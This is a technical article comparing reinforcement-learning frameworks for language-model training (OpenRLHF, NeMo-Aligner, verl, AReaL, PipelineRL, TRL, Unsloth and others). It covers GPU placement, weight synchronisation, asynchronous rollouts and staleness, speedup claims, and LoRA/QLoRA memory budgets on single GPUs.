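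In the same tests, weight synchronisation took only 2.5% of the running time for a 70B policy on 32 GPUs. The 36.4% that Sheng and colleagues give for designs with separate GPUs is a maximum and looks far from typical.

OpenRLHF loads models directly from Hugging Face's Transformers, so trying a new architecture is easy. Its code is also short, at 8,523 lines in a 2025 count by its developers, compared with 19,071 for TRL and 32,325 for verl. DeepSpeed-Chat had only 2,378, but line counts mean little when a framework relies on another library for most of its functions. Sheng and colleagues say that changing which models exchange data is harder, because each model runs its own program and a change in one requires changes in the others. OpenRLHF no longer keeps the models strictly separate. Users could already have the policy share GPUs with the reference model, and the critic with the reward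 model, in 2024, and OpenRLHF now has a colocated mode too.

### A compiled engine for generation

NVIDIA built NeMo-Aligner on Megatron, which already handled very large models, and added its own inference engine, TensorRT-LLM. *NeMo-Aligner* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a PPO setup with two separate jobs. One holds the policy and the reference model, and the other holds the critic and the reward model. Each job keeps its frozen model's weights in CPU memory and moves them to the GPU only when needed.

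At the start of the run, TensorRT-LLM compiles the policy into optimised code for the GPU. Compiling is slow, so after each update the framework overwrites the weights in the compiled engine instead of building a new one. If memory allows, it drops pipeline parallelism for generation and uses only tensor parallelism, which keeps communication between GPUs inside one machine.

Shen and colleagues then removed these features one at a time, with a 70B policy and a 70B critic on 96 H100s:

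| Setup | Time per step | Relative to full system |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 53.7 s | 1.00 |
| No overlap between the two jobs | 82.8 s | 1.54 |
| Recompiling instead of overwriting weights | 169.0 s | 3.15 |
| Pipeline parallelism kept for generation | 207.6 s | 3.87 |
| No TensorRT-LLM | 372.2 s | 6.93 |

This kind of experiment is more informative than a comparison with another framework because everything else stays the same. Shen and colleagues did not compare the system with another framework, but they showed that it could run PPO on the 405B Llama 3.1 using 1,008 H100s, a scale few others had reported. A step took 165 seconds, including 140 for generation and under six for training. In 16-bit precision, the weights alone take 810 GB, more than the 640 GB of GPU memory on a machine with eight H100s, so generation did need pipeline parallelism here.

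The compiled engine stays in GPU memory during training and leaves less room for activations, so the trainer has to recompute them. Megatron also needs its own version of each model architecture, so a newly released model may take a lot of programming before anyone can train it. NVIDIA kept Megatron for NeMo-RL, but *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) used it with vLLM for generation.

### One controller and a cheaper switch

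Software for large models normally runs a copy of the program on every GPU, and each copy handles only its own part of the work. This is fast because no central process has to send an instruction for every operation. But in RLHF the models must pass data to one another, and each "send" in the policy's program needs a matching "receive" in the critic's, so a researcher who wants to remove the critic has to edit both programs.

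In verl, Sheng and colleagues kept the many programs inside each model and put a single controller above them. The controller is an ordinary Python script that calls one model after another. It handles only references to the data, while the data itself moves directly between GPUs. Each operation has a rule for collecting its output from however many GPUs produced it and distributing it to however many need it next. PPO takes eight lines in this script. Safe-RLHF, which adds a model that scores safety, takes five more. ReMax, which has no critic, requires deleting the critic's lines and adding a second call to generate text.

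verl also makes the switch between training and generation cheaper. Suppose that four GPUs each hold a quarter of the policy for training, and that generation needs two copies, each in two halves. The obvious grouping puts GPUs 1 and 2 together for the first copy and 3 and 4 for the second. GPU 2 then needs the second half of the model, although its training quarter belongs to the first half. It has to fetch two quarters and keep its old one as well. Sheng and colleagues instead pair GPU 1 with GPU 3, and GPU 2 with GPU 4:

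| GPU | Quarter held for training | Half needed, obvious grouping | Half needed, verl's grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first | first | first |
| 2 | second | second | first |
| 3 | third | first | second |
| 4 | fourth | second | second |

In verl's grouping, each GPU already holds half the weights it needs for generation and fetches the other half, a quarter of the model, from its neighbour. With two such sets of four GPUs and a 70B policy, each GPU receives 35 GB, compared with about 123 GB in DeepSpeed-Chat's method. Sheng and colleagues report that the switch from training to generation took 55% less time on average than in rival systems. Being free to choose the layout for generation also helped. Splitting a 7B policy over two GPUs, instead of the eight they used for training, cut generation time by 60%.

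verl supports any placement of the models, so its developers could compare the placements used by DeepSpeed-Chat, OpenRLHF and NeMo-Aligner within one codebase. With 16 to 64 GPUs, DeepSpeed-Chat's approach of colocating all the models was fastest. NeMo-Aligner's two groups were fastest with a 34B policy on 96 or 128 GPUs, and OpenRLHF's approach of giving each model its own GPUs was fastest with a 13B policy on 128. Because the batch size was fixed, sharing every model across all the GPUs in a large cluster left each GPU with too little work. This comparison is probably the best evidence on placement from that period, and it shows that each of the three older designs was the best choice for some combination of model and cluster size.

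verl's flexibility costs a lot of code, and the controller may limit its size. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes the single controller as a common bottleneck in large-scale training. *DistFlow* (2025) removes it and reports tests on up to 512 GPUs. *MindSpeed RL* (2025), which concerns training on Huawei's Ascend chips, adds that moving data between workers sometimes takes more than half the time. Sheng and colleagues had found the controller's overhead negligible, but they tested at most 128 GPUs and sequences of about 2,000 tokens.

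Whatever the resharding method, the whole batch waits for its longest rollout, which can waste a lot of time in long reasoning runs. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports that more than 46% of GPU resources sit idle in systems such as verl. This idle time is the main reason many developers now let generation and training overlap.

### How much faster is each framework?

These systems' developers have published large speedups over rival systems. The speedups are for whole training steps, and the table gives the range or the average where several models were tested.

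| Claim by | Rival | Claimed speedup | Policy size | GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | Colossal-AI | 6 to 19 times | up to 6.7B | 8 A100 |
| OpenRLHF, 2024 | DeepSpeed-Chat, tuned | 1.82 to 2.5 times | 7B to 70B | 16 or 32 A800 |
| Sheng and colleagues | DeepSpeed-Chat 0.14.0 | 3.67 times on average | 7B to 70B | 8 to 128 A100 |
| Sheng and colleagues | OpenRLHF 0.2.5 | 3.25 times on average | 7B to 70B | 8 to 128 A100 |
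| Sheng and colleagues | NeMo-Aligner 0.2.0 | 12.52 times on average | 7B to 70B | 8 to 128 A100 |
| OpenRLHF, 2025 | verl 0.4.0 | 1.22 to 1.68 times | 1.5B to 14B | 8 H200 |

These numbers contradict one another, so they can't be multiplied into a ranking. If verl is 3.67 times as fast as DeepSpeed-Chat and 3.25 times as fast as OpenRLHF, then OpenRLHF should be about 13% faster than DeepSpeed-Chat, but OpenRLHF's developers measured a lead of at least 82%. Multiplying verl's lead over OpenRLHF by OpenRLHF's later lead over verl would make OpenRLHF four to five and a half times as fast in the second test as in the first. Changes to OpenRLHF may explain part of that gap, since the first test used version 0.2.5 and the second used 0.8.5.

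Testing an old version of a framework can produce a very large speed gap. The NeMo-Aligner release that Sheng and colleagues tested generated text without a KV cache. In NVIDIA's own tests, switching to TensorRT-LLM, which has one, made the whole step almost seven times as fast. Much of the 12.52-fold gap therefore probably comes from the missing cache.

The workloads differ just as much. Yao and colleagues paired their policies with a reward model of only 350 million parameters and generated 256 tokens per response. Sheng and colleagues made all four models the same size and forced every response to exactly 1,024 tokens, because some rival frameworks could not handle uneven lengths efficiently. This was fair to those rivals, but it removed the wait for the longest rollout, which dominates real reasoning runs. OpenRLHF's 2025 test allowed up to 8,000 tokens and used DAPO, a variant of GRPO,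 so it hardly tested where to put four large models. It also processed one sequence at a time on each GPU to avoid running out of memory, though an experienced user of either framework would probably try to raise that number.

OpenRLHF's range of 1.22 to 1.68 also doesn't match the paper's own step times. The paper describes the range as the geometric mean over four response lengths for each model size, but the step times give 1.15, 1.18 and 1.39 for the three sizes. No single setting exceeds 1.56, so an average of 1.68 is impossible. OpenRLHF was still faster in all 12 settings, though by as little as 3% in one of them. The paper's explanation for the lead is weak because it credits DAPO, which both frameworks were running. The paper also claims a 3.6-fold lead over DeepSpeed-Chat, whose time it gives as 855.09 seconds. That matches the 2024 paper's result for a 7B policy to the hundredth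 of a second, so the developers almost certainly reused the old DeepSpeed-Chat measurement and compared it with a new one for OpenRLHF.

Later papers have relied on such figures anyway. *AsyncFlow* (2025) cites verl's 3.25-fold lead as a reason not to test OpenRLHF again, and *DistFlow* leaves out the other synchronous frameworks because they are slower than verl. *Laminar* (2025) instead rebuilds competing designs on top of verl to keep differences in the surrounding code from affecting the result. This is a good way to compare designs, but it doesn't show which finished package is faster.

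Comparisons by people who have no framework to promote are rare. The clearest is in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), whose team needed to choose between verl and TRL for its own work. With a 7B vision-language model, verl processed 4,600 tokens per second per GPU on one moderation task, and TRL processed 1,854. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the figures were 1,500 and 730. OpenRLHF's developers similarly found their framework 3.1 times as fast as TRL on GSM8K. It therefore seems believable that verl and OpenRLHF are two to three times as fast as TRL at this scale.

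The evidence is split on whether verl or OpenRLHF is faster. *RLHFSpec*, which adds a faster generation method to verl, reports speedups of up to 3.01 times over OpenRLHF and 1.50 times over plain verl. That would make plain verl about twice as fast as OpenRLHF, whereas OpenRLHF's developers had reported a month earlier that OpenRLHF was faster. *RLHFSpec* attributes the gap to OpenRLHF keeping several sets of weights on the GPUs, which left less memory and forced it to train in smaller batches. But the *RLHFSpec* team built on verl, so they presumably knew better how to tune verl than OpenRLHF. Newer frameworks make similar claims. RLinf, which also trains models that control robots, claims 1.07 to 1.70 times the speed of verl and slime on mathematics.

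The research firm SemiAnalysis tested open frameworks with help from the developers of verl and slime, and concluded that efficiency depends mainly on matching training speed to generation speed. If so, how a user divides the GPUs between training and generation may matter as much as which library they install, and a short trial with the intended model and response length would be more useful than any figure in the table.

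### When the larger systems are worth the trouble

TRL's GRPO trainer does everything, from drawing prompts to copying the new weights, in a single function call, so a user can read the code from top to bottom and trace an error to its source. vLLM can share the training GPUs or run as a separate server, but either way the trainer waits until every rollout is finished. For a model that fits on one machine, the time lost to waiting may well be less than the days someone would spend learning a larger system.

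Ray can place models on different machines, restart workers that crash, and move tens of gigabytes of rollouts between processes on one machine without copying them. It also adds a scheduler and a data store, and spreads error messages over many processes. Hugging Face suggests that this added complexity can be worthwhile for multi-day production runs on 64 or more GPUs. PRIME-RL uses plain Python coordination instead, which is easier to debug when one team controls the whole cluster. Choosing Megatron is a separate decision that can add a conversion step. slime has to convert models from the Hugging Face format before training, while verl and NeMo-RL can also load them directly if the user trains with FSDP.

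Frameworks have less choice with MoE models because ZeRO cuts every expert into slices and spreads them over all the GPUs, so each pass through the model has to gather every expert. The arithmetic is still sparse, but the GPUs exchange as much data as for a dense model of the same total size. Expert parallelism avoids this by leaving the experts in place and moving the tokens, which are much smaller. Hugging Face's March 2026 survey found that verl, slime, ROLL and NeMo-RL supported expert parallelism through Megatron, and PRIME-RL through FSDP with an added expert-parallel layer. Libraries that relied on ZeRO alone, such as open-instruct, could load an MoE model but lost most of the benefit of its design.

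Expert parallelism makes weight synchronisation harder, because the trainer must collect the experts from all the GPUs that hold them before passing them to the inference engine. But most of the largest open models are now mixtures of experts, so a team that wants to train one in full has good reason to accept the added complexity from the start.

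## What changes when generation and training run at the same time?

Hugging Face estimated in its March 2026 survey of 16 libraries that generating 512 long rollouts from a 32B model would take 3.7 hours on one H100. This assumes about 16 million tokens, generated with vLLM at roughly 1,200 tokens per second. Eight GPUs would cut the time to about 28 minutes if speed grew in proportion, but a synchronous framework does no training while it waits.

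Speed doesn't grow in proportion, because rollouts differ in length. The same prompt can produce one rollout of 1,000 tokens and another of 32,000, and GRPO cannot compute any advantages for a group until every rollout in it has a reward. *DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports rollout lengths at Meituan, a Chinese delivery company that trains its own models. After 100 training steps, the longest rollout had 30,720 tokens and the average had 3,536. If every rollout kept its place on a GPU until the longest one finished, those places would be idle 88% of the time.

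Adding GPUs hardly speeds up the longest rollout, and it leaves each GPU with fewer rollouts to process at once. *PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 7B model's throughput on one H100 rose almost in proportion to the number of simultaneous sequences, up to 128. Below that number, doubling the GPUs mostly halves each GPU's throughput.

### Two pools and a buffer

Most developers now use a *disaggregated* design, with one pool of GPUs for generation and another for training. The inference engines generate continuously and put finished rollouts into a buffer. Whenever a batch is ready, the trainer takes it from the buffer, updates the policy, and sends the new weights to the inference engines. The trainer can use short rollouts while longer ones are still running.

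Running generation and training at the same time increases throughput by removing the wait for the longest rollouts and keeping the generation batches large. Splitting the GPUs between the two jobs doesn't increase throughput by itself. Suppose generation needs three quarters of the GPU time. With perfect scaling, 64 GPUs that alternate between the jobs finish as many batches per hour as a split of 48 for generation and 16 for training.

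Putthe trainer and generator on separate GPUs can add to the gain by freeing memory, which lets each spread the model over fewer GPUs and process larger batches. *LlamaRL* (2025), a paper on Meta's in-house framework, includes a proof that such a disaggregated system can always be faster than a synchronous one. But the proof covers only synchronous systems that must split the model the same way for training and generation, a restriction verl had already removed.

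Hugging Face writes that all 16 libraries in its survey arrived at the disaggregated design independently, but they agree partly because it chose libraries built for asynchronous training. One of them, ART, actually collects every rollout before it starts training. The survey is better evidence of how the libraries differ, starting with buffer depth.

With a queue depth of one, as in OAT or slime's simpler asynchronous mode, the engines generate the next batch while the trainer works on the current one. The rollouts are then one update old (a *staleness* of one). This hides the training time, but each batch still waits for its longest rollout. verl, SkyRL and PRIME-RL allow several batches in the queue, and PipelineRL uses a continuous stream.

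A deeper buffer keeps both pools busier and makes the data older. Fu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *AREAL*, control this trade-off by starting a new rollout only if

$$\left\lfloor\frac{N-1}{B}\right\rfloor\le i+\eta$$

where $N$ is the number of rollouts requested so far, $B$ the batch size, $i$ the number of updates completed, and $\eta$ the greatest staleness allowed. With batches of 512, ten completed updates and $\eta=4$, $N$ can reach 7,680. The trainer has used 5,120 of those, so up to five batches may be running or waiting. With $\eta=0$ only one batch may be, and the system is synchronous again.

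### Getting the weights across

Most of the surveyed libraries send weights with NCCL, NVIDIA's software for communication between GPUs. According to Hugging Face, a transfer typically takes 100 to 500 milliseconds, or about 20 milliseconds with verl, which packs many small tensors together. Large models can take far longer. *LlamaRL* reports that OpenRLHF's transfer takes 4.32 seconds for a 7B model and 111.65 seconds for a 70B model, and attributes this to slow reloading of the weights in the engine, not the network.

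In Meta's framework, each training GPU writes its piece of the model directly into the memory of the generation GPUs. This took 1.15 seconds for the 70B model and 2.31 seconds for Llama 3.1 405B. Open tools have since adopted much the same idea. LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026) describes a version for SGLang in which every training GPU sends its share, instead of a few GPUs broadcasting everything. vLLM (2026) added a method that records how the engine's loading code slices each tensor, so the trainer can make the same slices and send each inference GPU only the part it needs.

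### Rollouts caught halfway

When new weights arrive, hundreds of rollouts may be unfinished. The libraries deal with them in four main ways:

| What happens to the rollout | Example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| It continues, and the weights change between two tokens | PipelineRL | Part of the KV cache comes from old weights |
| The engine aborts it and resumes from the saved tokens | SkyRL | The engine must recompute the KV cache |
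| It finishes under the old weights before the engine loads new ones | open-instruct, by default | GPUs wait for the longest rollout |
| The framework cancels it | PRIME-RL, for groups that are too old | The tokens already generated are lost |

The same library can belong in different rows. The AReaL paper describes interrupting rollouts and recomputing their caches, but Hugging Face found that AReaL's code in March 2026 let running rollouts finish. PRIME-RL normally lets rollouts continue across updates, according to *INTELLECT-3* (2025), the report on a model that Prime Intellect trained with it. open-instruct can also let rollouts continue, but it sends one parameter tensor at a time, so the engine may compute a token with new weights in some layers and old weights in others.

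SemiAnalysis calls PipelineRL the de facto approach in open-source reinforcement learning. That is true of the general idea, which is to let the generation and training pools run at different speeds with a limit on staleness. But according to Hugging Face's survey, only PipelineRL and, optionally, open-instruct never stop generation for a weight update.

PPO can validly use a rollout produced by two sets of weights, even though it assumes a single old policy. Fu and colleagues prove that such a rollout can be treated as coming from one policy, which might, for example, follow version 5 for the first thousand tokens and version 6 after that. The importance ratio still has a clear meaning, provided that the framework stores the probability each token had when the engine generated it.

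If the engine keeps the old KV cache after a weight update, the new weights use vectors that the old weights computed. Piché and colleagues tested this with a 7B model, sequences of up to 2,048 tokens and a maximum staleness of 32. Keeping the old cache moved the token probabilities only slightly further from the current policy's than recomputing it did. Rollouts generated entirely with old weights were much further away. It is less clear whether this holds for reasoning traces of 30,000 tokens. *Motif 3* (2026), a report on a language model, describes keeping the cache in production runs, but with a staleness limit of one update.

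Hu and colleagues avoid mixed rollouts by running several versions of the policy at once. Each rollout finishes under the weights it started with, while new prompts go to the latest version. As an old version runs out of work, the system gives its GPUs to a newer one and moves any unfinished rollouts, with their caches, to other GPUs that hold the same version. Without this reassignment, generation for Meituan's 560B mixture-of-experts model took 2.30 times as long as in the synchronous system. *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a simpler way to avoid mixed rollouts, in which each generation worker finishes its current small batch before loading new weights.

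### Dropping, limiting or reweighting old data

A framework can discard rollouts beyond a certain age. NeMo-RL, for example, labels each rollout with the policy version that produced it and drops those that are too old. This wastes the compute used to generate them. A strict age limit also removes long rollouts more often, because they take longer to generate and are therefore more likely to be stale. In Hu and colleagues' logs, responses that were one update old had a median of 1,495 tokens, compared with 1,015 for fresh ones. Many of the long responses removed this way come from harder problems.

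*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the age a rollout gains during generation from the age it gains waiting in the buffer. Its method, PACE, counts waiting time in full but adjusts generation time for how far the policy has drifted on the text generated so far. It also adjusts its strictness as the buffer fills and empties. PACE should be fairer to long rollouts than a single cutoff.

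AReaL and SkyRL limit the queue, which prevents most stale data but leaves inference GPUs idle whenever the limit stops new requests. If the limit is tight, one very long rollout can delay the rest, which is the problem asynchronous training was meant to solve. Fu and colleagues therefore recommend a generous limit, combined with a training objective that can handle older data.

The usual way to cope is to multiply each token's gradient by its importance ratio. A token that had probability 0.10 when the engine generated it and has 0.20 now counts twice. No rollout goes to waste, but a few tokens with large ratios can dominate the gradient and make it noisy. Piché and colleagues therefore cap the ratio at 5, and *LlamaRL* recommends a cap between 2 and 10. (The same cap helps with numerical differences between the two engines, which exist even when the weights are identical.)

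The effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/(N\sum w^2)$ for $N$ tokens with weights $w$, is one measure of the damage. It equals 1 when all the weights are equal. If nine tokens have weight 1 and a tenth has weight 5, it falls to 0.58, so the ten tokens carry about as much information as six fresh ones.

PPO's clip causes a separate problem with old data. Suppose a good token had probability 0.10 under the old weights, and later updates have already raised it to 0.13. The ratio is 1.3, above the usual limit of 1.2, so the token contributes no gradient before the new update has even begun. Fu and colleagues use an objective that keeps the two jobs of the ratio apart:

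$$\frac{p_t^{\text{prox}}}{p_t^{\text{gen}}}\min\big(u_t\hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(u_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big),\qquad u_t=\frac{p_t}{p_t^{\text{prox}}}$$

Here $p_t^{\text{gen}}$ is the token's probability at generation, $p_t^{\text{prox}}$ its probability just before the current update, and $p_t$ its probability now. In the example, $u_t$ starts at 1, so the token can still contribute to the policy update, and the factor in front gives it a weight of 1.3. Computing $p_t^{\text{prox}}$ requires another pass over every batch.

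Many systems combine these methods. PRIME-RL uses all three, and open-instruct has a queue limit with optional reweighting.

### What the main experiments found

| System | Policy and hardware | Compared with | Speedup | Staleness | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AReaL | 1.5B to 32B, cluster of 512 H800s | Synchronous systems | Up to 2.77 times | Limit of 4 for code, 8 for mathematics | Equal or better |
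| PipelineRL | 7B, 128 H100s | Alternating, 32 updates per batch | About 2 times | About 50 for the oldest tokens | Similar to comparable models |
| LlamaRL | 8B and 70B on 256 H100s, 405B on 1,024 | Synchronous, colocated | 2.52, 3.98 and 10.7 times | One update or more | Equal at 8B, the only size compared |
| DORA | 32B, 128 H800s | Synchronous | 2.12 times | Limit of 3 | Equal reward over 100 steps |

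Fu and colleagues trained models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, on mathematics and code. They report a maximum speedup of 2.77 times in their abstract and 2.57 in their introduction. They also found that accuracy held up with data several updates old, which matters much more than this discrepancy. They report that throughput grew in proportion to the number of GPUs, up to 512.

Piché and colleagues started from the Qwen 2.5 7B base model and trained it for 1,000 updates on 17,000 mathematics problems, with 48 GPUs generating and 80 training. A system that alternates between generation and training has to generate a very large batch to keep all 128 GPUs busy, then make many updates from it. With 8 or 16 updates per batch, the alternating version learned as much from each rollout as PipelineRL did, but took longer. With 32 updates per batch it eventually became unstable, and with 64 it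 diverged. PipelineRL reached the same reward as the 32-update version in about half the time.

That factor of two is partly an estimate. Piché and colleagues made PipelineRL imitate an alternating system, timed the imitation on fewer GPUs and corrected for the difference. They did not test against verl or another finished framework. The trained model seems about as good as Open-Reasoner-Zero, which started from the same base model. With a larger batch, it solved 84.6% of MATH-500 and 19.8% of the AIME 2024 competition problems, compared with about 82% and 20% for Open-Reasoner-Zero. Piché and colleagues expect little gain on a small cluster, where each GPU has plenty to generate anyway, or on tasks where all responses have the same length.

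Much of LlamaRL's 10.7-fold speedup in the table comes from better layouts and lower precision, which disaggregation made easier to use. The synchronous system split each copy of the 405B model over 64 GPUs and took 635.8 seconds per step. Using separate GPU pools for generation and training, with each copy split over 32 GPUs, reduced this to 240.8 seconds. Splitting each copy over 16 GPUs and generating more rollouts together reduced it to 100.5 seconds, 6.3 times as fast as the baseline. The rest of the speedup came from storing the generator's weights in 8 bits and splitting them over only eight GPUs.

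*LlamaRL* reports that its 8B and 70B runs were sporadically unstable on more complicated mixtures of training data until the loss was reweighted by the importance ratio.

DORA was 2.12 times as fast as synchronous training, but only 1.11 times as fast as Meituan's own version of resuming unfinished rollouts under new weights. Hu and colleagues also compared it with slime, which produced 13,000 tokens per second in synchronous mode and 19,300 when it resumed unfinished rollouts, against 34,000 for DORA. The 1.11 ratio implies that Meituan's resuming version produced about 31,000, so most of DORA's lead over slime comes from something other than running several policy versions at once. With the 560B model on 4,096 accelerators, DORA generated rollouts 3.6 times as fast as Meituan's synchronous system on mathematics and up to 6.2 times as fast on agent tasks.

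The evidence that DORA preserves quality is weaker than the evidence that it speeds up training. Its reward stayed close to that of synchronous training, but the version with only one step of delay ended lower despite using fresher data, so staleness can't fully explain the difference. Hu and colleagues also claim that stale responses are no worse than fresh ones on problems of equal difficulty. But they seem to measure difficulty by the pass rate of the same responses, so if stale responses did worse, their problems would be classed as harder. In the hardest category of one comparison, fresh and stale responses both pass exactly 6.25% of the time, or one response in a group of 16. The reward curves are therefore better evidence about quality than the comparisons by difficulty.

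None of this establishes how many updates of lag are safe. open-instruct's default limit is one, though its production runs use eight. PipelineRL tolerated tokens about 50 updates old, while the alternating system was unstable with 32 updates per batch. This is probably because only the early tokens of long rollouts get that old in PipelineRL. Its effective sample size was about the same as the alternating system's with eight updates per batch. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) lists one method as stable at a lag of 128 and another, μ-GRPO, with a staleness setting of 1,024, both on models of at most 8B parameters. The effect of an update on the policy also depends on the learning rate and batch size, so a limit from one set-up may not suit another.

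### TRL sends only the weights that changed

TRL was still fully synchronous when Hugging Face published its survey, which it wrote partly to prepare for an asynchronous GRPO trainer. Hugging Face planned to use a bounded queue and label every token with the version of the policy that produced it. By May 2026 the trainer was in TRL's experimental section, and Hugging Face's *Shipping a Trillion Parameters With a Hub Bucket* (2026) described a more efficient way for it to send weights.

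The method works because each update leaves about 99% of the weights unchanged in bf16, the usual 16-bit format. Bf16 has only 128 values between one power of two and the next, so rounding removes any change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight. A typical weight is about 0.019, so the threshold is about 0.00007. At a learning rate of 0.000003, Adam changes a weight by roughly 0.000003 per update, about 1/25 of that threshold. The trainer's 32-bit copy still records these changes, and the 16-bit value changes once enough of them have accumulated. Hugging Face cites measurements on five models of up to 7B parameters over 400 updates, in which the unchanged share averaged about 99% and never fell below 98%.

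TRL compares the 16-bit weights before and after each update and saves the positions and new values of the ones that changed to a file. Hugging Face's developers first tried to predict the changes from Adam's running averages, but this found only about 30% of them. The trainer uploads the file to online storage while vLLM keeps generating. vLLM then pauses, downloads the file and applies the changes. Every tenth transfer contains the full model, so a new inference server can load that copy and apply the later changes.

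For Qwen3-0.6B, this cut the transfer from 1.2 GB to between 20 and 35 MB. In one logged example, the whole process took 9.4 seconds, but generation stopped for only 1.1 seconds. The trainer and vLLM don't need to share a network, so Hugging Face could run them on separate machines to train a model to play Wordle. People who train only LoRA adapters have little to send even without this method.

The trillion-parameter figure in the title comes from Fireworks, which found that the changes to a model of that size took up 20.3 GiB out of 1,024. Hugging Face had not yet measured its own method with a trainer spread over several machines. For a 405B model inside one fast cluster, it estimates that the pause would shrink from about eight seconds to a couple, a useful but modest improvement. Between data centres with a 1 GB/s connection, the transfer itself would take about six seconds instead of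 13 minutes. TRL's version needs a full 16-bit copy of the model in CPU memory on both sides.

Other libraries now offer the same kind of transfer. verl's *Delta Weight Sync* documentation page (last updated in July 2026) also gives the unchanged share as over 99%, and describes a checksum that confirms the weights arrive intact. NeMo-RL has an optional version for remote vLLM workers. According to NVIDIA's *Remote Sparse-Delta vLLM Refit*, it works only with policies trained with Megatron and with unquantised 16-bit weights in the inference engine, so it can't be combined with the 8-bit generation that gave LlamaRL part of its speed.

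## What can be trained on a single GPU, and whom does that help?

Training every weight of a 7-billion-parameter model takes at least 112 GB of memory, and most people who want to try preference training have one GPU with 16 to 80 GB. The usual solution is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to each weight matrix. The trainer then needs gradients and optimiser state only for these additions, which are often less than 1% of the parameters.

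### LoRA and QLoRA

Each layer of the model multiplies its input by weight matrices. LoRA replaces a matrix $W$, which has $d_{\text{out}}$ rows and $d_{\text{in}}$ columns, with

$$W'=W+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where $B$ has $d_{\text{out}}$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $d_{\text{in}}$ columns. The user chooses the rank $r$, often between 8 and 64, and $\alpha$ scales the addition. The trainer updates only $A$ and $B$, which together form an *adapter*. $B$ normally starts at zero, so the policy is identical to the base model when training begins.

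A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, $A$ and $B$ have 65,536 each, so the adapter has 131,072, or 0.8% as many. The product $BA$ is still a full-size matrix, but it can change the layer's output in only 16 independent directions.

QLoRA also stores each frozen weight in 4 bits, which can represent only 16 values. The usual format, NF4, spaces those values closely around zero, where most weights lie, and keeps a separate scale for each small block of weights. The GPU converts the weights back to 16 bits whenever it computes with them, while the adapters stay in higher precision. A 70B model takes about 35 GB in this form, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists fine-tuning one on a single 48 GB GPU as QLoRA's main advantage.

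The conversion takes time. *Energy- and Memory-Efficient PEFT Methods for Personalized On-Device SLMs on Consumer GPUs* (2026) gives these measurements for supervised training of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters:

| Method | GPU memory | Training time | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full training | 22.9 GB | 34 minutes | 0.954 |
| LoRA | 16.5 GB | 19 minutes | 0.959 |
| QLoRA | 4.2 GB | 31 minutes | 0.952 |

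QLoRA used 12 GB less memory than LoRA. Storing the weights in fewer bits can account for less than 2 GB of that, because the whole model takes only 2.2 GB in 16 bits. The rest probably comes from recomputing activations instead of storing them, which common QLoRA set-ups do by default. Recomputation would also explain part of QLoRA's extra time.

### Why DPO fits more easily than GRPO

Rank-16 adapters on every matrix of a typical 7B model have about 40 million parameters. Each parameter takes 16 bytes including its gradient and optimiser state, for a total of about 0.6 GB. If the trainer saves only the input to each of 32 layers and recomputes the rest, activations take about 0.26 MB per token. The table applies these figures to QLoRA with 4,000-token responses and uses the cache size of Llama 3.1 8B.

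| | DPO | GRPO, eight rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen 4-bit weights | 3.5 GB | 3.5 GB |
| Adapters, gradients and optimiser state | 0.6 GB | 0.6 GB |
| Saved activations | 2.1 GB for one pair | 1.0 GB for one rollout at a time |
| Inference engine's copy of the weights | none | 3.5 GB |
| KV cache | none | 4.2 GB |
| Total | 6.2 GB | 12.8 GB |

A real run needs several more gigabytes for temporary results. DPO should still fit on a 16 GB card, but GRPO will be a tight fit. Neither method needs a separate reference model, because the base model with its adapters switched off serves as the reference.

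The gap widens with longer rollouts and 16-bit weights. Unsloth's *Memory Efficient RL* describes an 80 GB card split equally between the inference engine and the trainer. Each half holds a 16 GB copy of an 8B model, leaving 24 GB for the KV cache and 24 GB for everything else the trainer needs.

### The tools and how they fit together

PEFT, a Hugging Face library, adds adapters to a model, and TRL provides the trainers that update them. Unsloth and Axolotl build on TRL. Unsloth replaces parts of the model and training code with versions that use less memory, and Axolotl lets a user describe a whole run in a configuration file. According to Axolotl's *A Free and Open Source LLM Fine-tuning Framework*, its developers added an export in September 2026 to the format of llama.cpp, a program that runs models on ordinary computers.

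LLaMA-Factory also runs from a single script and had 69,000 GitHub stars in March 2026, more than three times as many as verl. LLaMA-Factory is a separate project from TRL, but Hugging Face notes that its DPO, KTO and PPO training all use TRL. Torchtune is more independent, with its own training recipes and PyTorch's quantisation library for QLoRA.

Tinker, a service from Thinking Machines, lets users train models without a GPU of their own. The user writes the training loop on an ordinary computer and calls functions that run on the company's cluster. Tinker can handle large models, but it trains only LoRA adapters and offers basic operations instead of a ready-made DPO or GRPO trainer. Its users avoid the work of running a cluster, but they depend on one company's choice of models and prices.

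### Where Unsloth's savings come from

Unsloth's best-known memory figures come from its founders. Daniel and Michael Han (2025), in *Long-context GRPO*, compared Unsloth with TRL for Llama 3.1 8B and eight rollouts of 20,000 tokens:

| Use of memory | TRL | Unsloth | What Unsloth does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 414 GB | 42 GB | Moves saved activations to CPU memory |
| GRPO loss | 78.3 GB | 9.8 GB | Computes the loss in pieces |
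| Inference engine's weights | 16 GB | 0 GB | Shares one copy with the trainer |
| KV cache for one rollout | 2.5 GB | 2.5 GB | Nothing |
| Total | 510.8 GB | 54.3 GB | |

No single GPU has 510.8 GB of memory, so this is a calculation, not a measured run. Most of the saving is in the first row and depends on a weak baseline. Storing only the layer inputs for eight such rollouts takes about 42 GB, the same as Unsloth's figure, even without moving anything to the CPU. The TRL figure therefore seems to be based on the trainer keeping every activation, and TRL users can avoid most of that memory use by turning on recomputation. Generating all eight rollouts at once would also add 17.5 GB to both totals.

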